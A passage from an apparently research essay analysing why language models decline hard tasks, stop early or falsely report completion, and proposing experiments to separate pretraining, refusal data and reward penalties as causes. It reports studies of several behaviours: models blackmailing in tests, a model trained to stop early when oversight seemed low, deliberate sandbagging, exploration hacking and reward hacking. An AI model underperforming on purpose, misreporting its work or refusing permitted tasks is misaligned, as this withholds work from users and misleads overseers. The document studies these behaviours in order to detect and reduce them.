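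Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a more lasting effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI. The share of tests in which a model used blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind survived reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* points out that Anthropic didn't show that the effect survives training with other aims.

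In the same work, Kutasov and colleagues propose that pretraining matters most in situations that safety training doesn't cover. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded Claude 4 for blackmail, and concluded that the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chats, so when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on expectations from pretraining. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this theory.

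An agent on a long unsupervised job might fall back on human habits in the same way if it had rarely trained on such jobs. This explanation is more convincing for parts of the work that developers seldom grade, such as updating a manual, than for programming, where they use a lot of reinforcement learning.

The documents a model was trained on earlier might also affect what it learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. By the same logic, a penalty for failure might teach one model to work more carefully and another to give up. But such documents don't always have the intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in a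 grader as compatible with good behaviour. Exploiting those flaws still led to broader misbehaviour.

### Examples of refusing

Some instruction-tuning examples are refusals. Tice and colleagues used a public collection of 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 (7%) of which came from safety datasets. Most refusals in such data probably concern harmful requests rather than difficult ones, but a model could still learn that refusing is normal for an assistant.

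Examples of admitting ignorance can teach a model to decline questions it could answer. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 questions that an older model got wrong and writes "I don't know" as the response to each. If the new model could answer 300 of them, those 300 examples teach it not to try. This happens without any penalty for failure, because the model is only learning to copy the responses.

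Outdated descriptions of a model's abilities could have a similar effect. Fortune reports that ChatGPT told some users it couldn't browse the internet, then seemed to remember that it could when one typed "yes you can". A model would behave this way if it had been trained on examples written before it had a browser, though the anecdote doesn't show that this was the cause.

Instruction tuning can also teach a model to stop early. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to complete only about the first 25 to 60% of a list of tasks. The model stopped early only when the system prompt implied little oversight, and it sometimes added a comment handing the rest back to the user. A second version learned from good responses to the same requests, so the difference in behaviour came from the training examples.

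Developers often use one model's responses to train another. If the first model tends to leave work unfinished, the second could learn to do the same, although no commercial developer would knowingly include examples of unfinished work. A penalty on the first model could then affect the second, even if the second was never penalised.

Outsiders usually can't check where a model's habit came from. *D-CORE* (2026) notes that the developers of current open models don't disclose their training data and methods, and that few organisations could afford the experiments needed to find which training stage is responsible. It makes this point about "lazy reasoning", by which it means repetitive reflection, not declining tasks. Ma and Liu suggest that early assistants wrote too much and that researchers overcorrected by penalising long answers. This is plausible, but their tests of finished models can't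 confirm it.

### Inability that looks like laziness

A model may leave work undone because it can't do better. Ma and Liu point out that small errors add up over the parts of a request, as they do over the moves of a long puzzle. If a model has a 90% chance of following each of ten instructions, and the errors are independent, it follows all ten only 35% of the time, even if it tries equally hard at every one.

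Errors like these would be scattered, so they can't explain every case. A model with a 90% chance of examining each of 80 files would miss about eight on average. The agent that reportedly opened only 11 of 80 must have had a different problem. It might have lost track of the list, which would still be a lack of ability, or stopped looking.

Short answers to hard problems are also ambiguous. A person who has no idea how to prove a theorem may write two lines and stop because they have nothing useful to add. A model might likewise stop early because more effort wouldn't make success more likely, not because it has learned to avoid hard problems.

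### How the causes can combine

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit the model already had, so it matters how often the model declines tasks at the start. A model that declines 2% of the time, as Bottman and Oblomkov's did before training, declines at least once in 15% of groups of eight attempts. For a model that declines once in 10,000 attempts, the figure is below 0.1%. The same penalty could therefore make the first model stop answering and leave the second almost unchanged. In that case, the habit and the penalty would both be causes, and removing either could prevent the problem.

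Imitation and reinforcement learning could lead a model to avoid hard tasks even without a penalty for errors. Without that penalty, training discourages the model from declining problems it sometimes solves, but doesn't change how it responds to problems it never solves. The model might therefore keep declining only the hardest problems.

This effect is probably weak on short questions, because models apply what they learn from one question to others. Song, Shi and Zhao found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models much less likely to decline even unanswerable questions. The effect could be stronger on long agent tasks, if those are different enough from the tasks the model solves in training.

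Reinforcement learning may also make a habit harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded a model for good behaviour, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Its score on one test of misalignment worsened by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. The evidence is preliminary, and the effect might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than that particular reward. If so, a habit of stopping early could also become harder to remove.

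### Does reinforcement learning neglect hard problems?

Reinforcement learning might leave a model weak at hard problems without teaching it to avoid them. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model can solve when it gets many tries. This can happen while the model's average score rises. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. The average rises from 26% to 48%, but the chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 128 tries falls from 92% to 12%.

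Other researchers disagreed that training is limited in this way. Liu and colleagues found that longer training let models solve more problems on artificial reasoning tasks, and Sun and colleagues found that models could develop new strategies for extremely hard ones.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these findings in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* by pointing to primacy bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on what one learned first. They argue that a pretrained model keeps using the features it learned from common examples, so reinforcement learning mostly improves what the model already does well and leaves rare or hard problems underexplored.

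They first tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Some digits were much more common than others in the pretraining data. At the setting for their main comparison, the most common digit would make up about 41% of the examples and the rarest about 3%. They then trained the network further with GRPO, rewarding it only for naming the right digit. After this training, it got a smaller share of test images right at least once in several tries. The share didn't shrink in a network that started from random weights. When they trained the pretrained network mainly on rare digits, the share rose at first, then fell because the network forgot the common ones.

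Nguyen and colleagues also examined public language models. The ones trained with reinforcement learning behaved almost exactly like a simple linear extrapolation from their starting weights. The KL divergence between the trained model and the extrapolation was between 0.04 and 0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on examples. They call this the "lazy regime", a term for training that barely changes a network's internal features, which has nothing to do with a model's effort. The models had different starting points and training data, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

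Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 7,500 maths problems. They trained the model once, discarded the problems it still never solved, and grouped the rest by how accurately it solved them. They then trained a new copy on each group. Accuracy improved clearly on the easier groups and hardly at all on the harder ones. The next table gives the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in 128 tries, and includes results from a similar experiment with Llama.

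| Model and training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, all problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama, before training | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama, all problems | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

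Training on hard problems always did better than training on all of them, but it didn't reliably improve on the starting model. Qwen gained about one point or less on two tests and lost about one on the third, while Llama scored below its starting point on two of the three. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

When they trained Qwen on hard problems for 2,048 steps instead of 512, the overall share of problems it could solve fell because it forgot how to solve some it used to solve. But the share kept rising on problems that the original model never solved. This supports their explanation of the debate, since forgetting barely lowers the score on a test where the model started out solving almost nothing.

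Some of the neglect of hard problems may have a simpler explanation than primacy bias. The researchers defined hard problems as those the model still did badly on after one round of training, so it isn't surprising that a second copy also struggled with them. GRPO also provides little training signal on problems the model rarely solves. The researchers used groups of 16 responses per problem, so a problem with a 1% chance of success gets at least one right answer in only 15% of groups. The model learns nothing about that problem from the other 85%. This would happen however the model had acquired its abilities.

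The study describes a model that tries hard problems but gets little better at them. It doesn't show that models avoid them. Its reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for declining. A user might mistake the model it describes for one that isn't trying. If developers later added a penalty for errors, the model's low chance of success would strengthen the incentive to decline.

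### Deliberate underperformance

Learned avoidance and sandbagging can look the same. If a model has learned to avoid failure, its behaviour should depend on its chance of success and the payoffs, while sandbagging should depend on what the model expects to happen if it does well.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on two chemistry tests, with no penalty for errors. It has information that developers will remove its knowledge of chemistry if it does well on the first test, but that the second has no consequences. Sandbagging could lower its score on the first test alone, while learned avoidance gives it no reason to treat the tests differently. If both tests instead had a penalty of λ = 20, the model would need a 95% chance of being right to break even by answering, so a model that followed the payoffs would decline the questions on both.

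Sandbagging models can do the tasks they fail, so training might get them to succeed. Carlsmith (2023), in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, proposes that if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has, they can nearly always use existing methods to train the model to do the task. In his example, a computer displays a blue banana only if someone hacks it. People who don't know how to hack the computer can still see the banana, so they know when to reward the model.

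The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the necessary knowledge, so training only has to get the model to use it, which it can do by reinforcing each success. Carlsmith's main argument against it is that the model might never succeed. People can train the model on demonstrations if they can do the task themselves, but if they can't and the model always fails, they have nothing to reward.

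A model might still avoid sandbagging on such a task because it couldn't rule out that people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, knew how to do it. In that case, the model's uncertainty would be preventing the sandbagging, not the training itself. Carlsmith says he is unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

If a model counts as capable of a task whenever a little training would make it succeed, the hypothesis is true by definition. It is more informative if researchers can establish the ability in another way, for example by making the model attempt the task.

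Carlsmith uses "sandbagging" to cover unintentional underperformance too, so Che and colleagues' collapsed models provide a partial test. Their 1.5B model could still answer the easy questions, and a program could check its answers, yet thousands of further training steps didn't make it answer voluntarily. This shows that an ability and a way to check it aren't enough if training depends on the model to produce the first successes. It doesn't refute Carlsmith, because developers could have trained the model on examples of answering.

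Evidence on deliberate sandbagging is mixed. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a study in which training reduced sandbagging even with weak supervision, as long as the model couldn't tell training from deployment. But the researchers had created the sandbagging themselves, the tasks were short, and their tests couldn't distinguish honest failure from sabotage. *Exploration Hacking* shows that models built to resist reinforcement learning can do so, but reports that today's most capable models don't pursue this on their own. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Redwood Research expects training to stop sandbagging easily in some areas but thinks it is unlikely to in others.

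Carlsmith's argument helps less with tasks that people can't check. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that developers might then have to hope that honest effort on checkable tasks carries over, and that it may not. Much of the missing work that Greenblatt reported was in the hard-to-grade parts of long jobs. A model could skip those parts deliberately, or because training never penalised the omission. His models usually admitted the gaps when asked, which fits the second explanation better.

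## How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the possible causes of avoidance by training models that differ in only one of them at a time. The experiments on avoidance described so far vary either the text or the reward, so they can't show how the two interact.

### What to measure

The main outcome should be the attempt rate on tasks where the models have the same chance of success. Otherwise, a more capable model would sensibly attempt more tasks, and the gap in attempt rates would reflect ability rather than avoidance.

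Researchers could require the model to attempt every task, estimate its chance of success on each, and group tasks by that chance, such as those it solves 60 to 80% of the time. They would then let the model decline tasks and count how many it attempts in each group. They need to repeat the forced attempts after training, because Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve ability unevenly.

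The estimates need a fair number of forced attempts. With 16 attempts per task, a model that really solves a task half the time has a 23% chance of scoring 60% or higher on it. With 64 attempts, that chance is about 5%.

The test instructions should state that there is no penalty for wrong answers or effort. A model that skips a task it would solve 70% of the time then gives up 0.7 points on average. Skipping is therefore much more informative than it was in the lifelines experiment, where the model had almost no chance of solving the puzzles and gave up almost nothing by skipping them.

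Long tasks need other measures, because an agent can accept a task and still not do all of it. One could give the agent tasks with ten separate requirements and write a hidden test for each requirement.

| Behaviour | What to count | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Requirements the agent hasn't touched when it stops with time and tokens left | Tell it to continue, and see whether it completes them |
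| Substituted task | Jobs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden tests of the full version | Name the missing part and ask for it |
| False completion | Requirements that the final report lists as done but that fail the hidden tests | Ask about each requirement separately |

The order of the requirements should be random. An agent that runs out of room will mostly miss the last ones, while an agent that avoids likely failures will miss the hard ones wherever they appear in the list.

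### Two sets of text and three reward rules

The experiment needs at least two sets of pretraining text, one ordinary and one without passages in which people give up on tasks or complain about lazy AI. Researchers would pretrain a model on each set, then train copies of each model under three reward rules.

| Reward rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
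| Penalty with an option to decline | 1 | −λ | 0 |
| Penalty without an option to decline | 1 | −λ | −λ |

This factorial design includes every combination of text and reward, so it can show whether the effect of a penalty depends on what the model has read.

The third rule is useful because it shouldn't teach avoidance. It penalizes every response that isn't right, including declining, so training pushes in the same direction as under the first rule, but 1 + λ times as hard. (The push is also stronger relative to the KL anchor, so researchers should turn the anchor off or strengthen it by the same factor.) If models trained under the third rule later declined more than success-only models, the incentive to decline couldn't be the reason.

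The penalties should fall on both sides of the critical value. If the models start out 60% accurate on the training tasks, that value is 1.5, and one could use λ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The algorithm shouldn't divide by the standard deviation, since that can erase the effect of the penalty's size when answers become rare.

Making the second set of text is probably the hardest part. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI with a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. Examples of giving up are harder to find with a word list, because a forum user may write "I don't have time for this" just before a good partial solution.

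Filtering out passages in which people give up would also tend to remove discussions of hard problems, because that is where people give up. This could change the model's ability and how much it gains from reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many hard problems were in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning helped most when the data included some hard problems but not many, raising the share of much harder problems the models could solve within 128 tries by over 22 percentage points. The gain was modest when pretraining had covered the harder material well. To avoid this, researchers could replace each deleted passage with one on the same topic and of similar difficulty in which the writer completes the task.

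Deleting both kinds of text at once keeps the experiment small, but a difference between the models wouldn't show which kind mattered. If the models did differ, a follow-up could remove only the complaints about AI.

### Penalties that have nothing to do with difficulty

A model trained with penalties for failure differs in two ways from one rewarded only for success. It can avoid penalties by declining tasks it would probably fail, and it receives many large negative rewards, which might disrupt its behaviour more generally. A control could separate these effects by giving a model the same number of penalties at random.

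Suppose that in one training step, the main run penalises 300 of 1,000 responses. The control would use the success-only reward but deduct λ points from 300 responses chosen at random, whether they are right, wrong or refusals. The penalties would then be unrelated to difficulty, and declining a task wouldn't make a penalty less likely.

Refusals can lose points too, because a control that penalised only attempts would itself teach the model to avoid hard tasks. At λ = 2 and a rate of 30%, each attempt would lose 0.6 points on average, so declining would score better on any task with less than a 60% chance of success.

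This control has a different purpose from Bottman and Oblomkov's random payments, which tested whether models kept trying because they were improving.

### New tasks, and then no penalty

To test whether avoidance carries over to other tasks, researchers could train the models on maths alone and then test them on factual questions, logic puzzles and small programming jobs. They would state in the prompt that there is no penalty for errors. If the penalty-trained model still declined tasks it could usually solve, and did so more often than the success-only model, its avoidance would have carried over to a setting where declining has no benefit.

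The next step is to continue training under the success-only rule and see whether the avoidance fades. How fast it fades should depend on how often the model still attempts hard tasks, since training can reinforce only the right answers it samples.

Lasting avoidance is therefore hard to interpret without the other runs. It could come from the pretraining text, in which case the success-only models should show it too, or the penalty could have caused it and left the model with too few attempts to learn from. Forcing the model to attempt tasks for a short period of training would test the second explanation. If it kept attempting them once it could decline again, the lack of attempts had been sustaining the avoidance.

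### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected attempt rates on new tasks with a matched chance of success and no stated penalty. Each comparison is with the success-only models, except in the last column.

| Explanation | Penalty with an option to decline | Penalty without the option, or at random | Removing text about giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties teach avoidance | Lower with both sets of text, mostly at high λ | No change | Little change |
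| Negative rewards of any kind discourage attempts | Lower | Lower | Little change |
| Models imitate people who give up | No change | No change | Higher under every reward rule |
| Reward amplifies a pretrained habit | Much lower with ordinary text, slightly lower with filtered text | No change | Much higher after penalties, slightly higher otherwise |
| Instruction tuning teaches refusal | No change | No change | No change, but lower after instruction tuning than before |
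| The model can't do the tasks | No change once the chance of success matches | No change | No change once the chance of success matches |

Testing two of the other suspected causes requires extra runs. To test whether length limits or a penalty on effort cause early stopping, researchers would vary them while keeping λ fixed. To test for sandbagging, they would vary what the model expects to happen if it does well.

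The idea that reward amplifies a pretrained habit is worth taking seriously because similar amplification has been found in another kind of behaviour. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on several sets of worked maths problems, each with a recognisable format. They then rewarded the models only for right answers. The models quickly settled on one format and almost stopped using the rest.

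One of their comparisons shows why testing the base models isn't enough. A model trained on four copies of one dataset started with that dataset's format in 62% of its answers and a second format in 28%, but reinforcement learning moved it almost entirely to the second format. Another model, trained on eight copies, started with a similar mix but moved almost entirely to the first format and became less accurate. Two base models could likewise decline equally often and still respond very differently to the same penalty, so researchers have to run reinforcement learning on both.

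### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment produced the attempt rates below, which are **invented** for illustration. They are for new tasks with a 60 to 80% chance of success and no stated penalty, after training at λ = 2.

| Pretraining text | Success only | Penalties at random | Penalty without an option | Penalty with an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 91% | 91% | 64% |
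| Filtered | 97% | 97% | 97% | 90% |

The penalty with an option to decline lowers the attempt rate by 28 points with ordinary text, but by only 7 with filtered text. The 21-point difference is the interaction between text and reward.

These results would favour the explanation that reward amplifies a pretrained habit. The rate falls from 92% to 64% when the pretraining text is the same, so imitation alone can't explain the fall. The fall is also four times as large after ordinary text, which wouldn't happen if penalties were the only cause. The random penalties changed almost nothing, so a general reaction to negative rewards isn't a good explanation either.

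The 7-point fall with filtered text has two possible causes. Penalties might teach some avoidance without help from pretraining, or the filter might have missed some of the text about giving up.

If the penalty instead lowered the rate by 28 points with both ordinary and filtered text, it would be the main cause. If the rate were about 70% under every reward rule with ordinary text and 95% with filtered text, imitation would be the main cause.

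Interactions in percentage points can be misleading when attempt rates start near 100%, because declining is already rare and has little room to fall. It helps to check the odds of declining as well. In the example, the penalty multiplies those odds by 6.5 with ordinary text (from 0.087 to 0.56) and by 3.6 with filtered text (from 0.031 to 0.11), so the interaction remains but looks smaller.

### How many tasks and training runs

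Suppose researchers want to distinguish an attempt rate of 80% from one of 70%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The usual formula for the number of tasks in each arm (each version of the training) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

The two numbers in the first bracket come from requiring a 5% significance level and 80% power. Distinguishing a rate of 80% from one of 75% would require about 1,090 tasks per arm.

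This calculation accounts only for chance variation in which tasks are in the test. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different models because they start from different random numbers. Someone who trained one model per arm and tested each on 10,000 tasks would know precisely how the two models differ, but not whether the reward rule caused the difference.

Scores can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek in three such runs, and its benchmark scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that they had been trying to interpret.

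They give a formula for the number of runs per arm. Adapted to an 80% chance of finding the effect, it is

runs = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference one wants to detect. Their σ was 4.4 points. For a difference of 10 points, the formula gives 3.04, so researchers would need at least four runs per arm. An interaction of 10 points needs twice as many, about seven runs for each combination of text and reward, because it is a difference between two differences.

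Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% range of 2.3 to 27.7 points, and at the top of that range the same test would need about 120 runs per arm. Their σ is for accuracy, and attempt rates could vary more or less. In the same three runs, the model's typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A sensible first step would be to repeat one arm several times and measure the variation before choosing the size of the experiment.

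Near the critical penalty, comparing averages may be misleading because some runs collapse and others recover. Bottman and Oblomkov describe two runs with the same settings that looked alike for the first 30 steps. The one that at first fell further recovered and ended up attempting most cases, while the other didn't. In that range, it makes more sense to let every run finish and count how many collapse. If all four runs collapse in one arm and none of four do in the other, the probability of a split that extreme in that direction is 1 in 70 when the arms don't really differ. With three runs in each arm, it is 1 in 20.

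The number of pretrained models matters too. Ten reinforcement learning runs from one base model show how much results vary between reinforcement learning runs, but not between pretraining runs. If only one base model is trained on each set of text, a chance difference in pretraining could be mistaken for an effect of the text. Tice and colleagues had this problem because they couldn't afford to repeat their runs.

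Each of their 6.9B models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. At $2 an hour, that is about $40,000 per model, so training three models on each of the two sets of text would cost about $240,000 before any reinforcement learning. The cost rises quickly with model size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a single 32B model at $2.75 million, at the same hourly price.

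A version that needs less compute would train an existing base model a little further on different documents. Tice and colleagues tried this with about 1 billion extra tokens, half from new documents about well-behaved AI and half repeated from earlier training. After instruction tuning and preference training, the model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout pretraining, so adding them late had nearly the same effect. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, this takes around 40 chip-hours instead of 20,000.

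Adding stories about AI systems that give up or persist tests something slightly different, though, because it can't remove what the model has already read. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tried similar additions in models with up to 110 billion parameters. It found that the additions could steer a model's motivation in simple settings, but that models learned rules robustly only if some stage of training included demonstrations. If adding a small number of documents had no effect on avoidance, the ordinary pretraining text could still be responsible for it.

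### Comparing saved checkpoints

Researchers can get some of the same information without training anything. If a developer releases checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training, outsiders can give each one the same tasks and forced attempts to find out when avoidance appears.

Avoidance of hard tasks in the base model would point to pretraining. A jump in avoidance after instruction tuning would point to the example responses. A jump after preference tuning would point to what people or grading models liked, and a jump after reinforcement learning would point to the rewards.

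Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, suits this purpose best. Ettinger and colleagues released its checkpoints, training data and code at 7B and 32B. One version reasons at length before answering and another answers directly. Both went through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. The team also released 7B models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If those models avoided hard tasks more than the base model did, instruction tuning couldn't be the cause.

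Instella-MoE, from September 2026, is another option. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six released checkpoints, from pretraining to the final reasoning model. But the last stage combines reinforcement learning on instruction following with training on guidance from several teacher models. If avoidance appeared at that stage, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had learned it from the rewards or from the teachers.

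Training stages don't always come in the same order. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports test results after each stage for an 8B and a 70B model, with reinforcement learning before preference tuning. In the 70B model, reinforcement learning cut the average chat response from 367 to 253 tokens, and preference tuning then raised it to 495. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss the initial drop. The shorter responses don't necessarily mean the model was making less effort, because reinforcement learning also improved its scores for following instructions. To add a test of avoidance, outside researchers would need the weights from each stage, not just the scores.

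Many older releases can't be used to isolate the effect of rewards. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation, compared 21 checkpoints from seven model families, with a base, an instruction-tuned and a further aligned version of each. In at least four families, the further aligned version was preference-tuned, so comparing it with the other versions doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The study's list of models also shows why one should check each model's ancestry, since the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 didn't come from the exact checkpoint published as its base model.

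Even with a complete set of checkpoints, a jump in avoidance after reinforcement learning could mean that rewards created it or that they amplified a tendency from pretraining, because each stage builds on the one before. And if the developers rewarded success without penalising errors, comparing the checkpoints can't show what penalties do.

However, Olmo 3 is openly released, so researchers could train copies of one of its checkpoints under the three reward rules. This would test the effect of penalties directly and cost much less than the full experiment, but it wouldn't show how much depends on the pretraining text.

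### What could mislead the comparison

**Base models that ignore instructions.** Like base Llama in the lifelines experiment, a base model may attempt every task only because it doesn't understand that it can skip. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which compared checkpoints of several models, had to give base models raw text and later checkpoints chat prompts, so the format changed along with the training. One of its tests avoided this by giving every checkpoint the same input and comparing the probabilities of the possible next words. Researchers could try the same here by showing each checkpoint a few solved and skipped tasks as plain text, then comparing the probability that it begins an answer with the probability that it writes "skip". They should also state a large penalty in some prompts to check whether the base model responds to it.

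A model may decline because its instruction-tuning examples included refusals. Tice and colleagues also had about 26,000 safety examples among their 270,000 preference pairs, so the problem isn't limited to instruction tuning. If the data is open, researchers can test this explanation by removing the refusals and repeating the tuning. Starting reinforcement learning from the base model avoids most of the problem but not all of it, because base training can also include instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning examples into the later part of Olmo 3's base training. The preference data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly also favoured concise responses, so that version may stop early because it learned to be brief.

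**Prompts that hint at a penalty.** Offering a model the option to decline can itself change what it does. Before any penalty training, the 7B model of Che and colleagues answered 91% of the questions it was able to answer, but only 51% once it had the option to decline. Researchers should therefore measure this drop before training and subtract it from any drop they find afterward. It would also help to vary the prompt's wording, for instance by telling the model that skipped tasks will go to someone else, which gives a reason for the option unrelated to errors.

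Some tests of task choice, including Anthropic's, ask a language model to rate how hard each task is. If the model being tested rates its own tasks and underestimates its ability, it will rate a task as hard and then avoid it, even if it would nearly always succeed. The result would look like sensible caution. Ratings from another model don't have this circularity, but they may not match what the tested model can do. Requiring the tested model to attempt the tasks and measuring how often it succeeds avoids both problems.

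**Formatting errors that look like failure.** A grader may count a good answer as wrong or missing because the model didn't write it in the expected form. In the three Greek training runs, 10%, 41% and 3% of responses lacked the requested answer line. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to have lost about 3 points on commonsense questions. When they asked the same questions in a stricter format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. An experiment on avoidance could underestimate the chance of success and also count badly formatted attempts as refusals. Researchers should read a sample of the responses from every arm to check for both errors.

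The full experiment is practical only with small models, which may not behave like large ones. In Zhao and colleagues' study, models with 150 million parameters ended up writing most answers as short programs, while models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data, ended up answering mostly in ordinary language. Che and colleagues' larger model recovered from its collapse and their smaller one didn't, but they ran the larger one only once. Researchers should repeat at least the most important arms at two or three model sizes to see whether the effect grows or shrinks.

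Small models also can't do the long jobs in which users most often report unfinished work. Tice and colleagues say that their 6.9B models lack the skills for realistic agent tests. Researchers could therefore use models trained from scratch to test whether text and penalties interact when a model decides whether to answer a question. To study early stopping, substituted tasks and false completion, they would have to start from larger open models and vary only the later stages of training.
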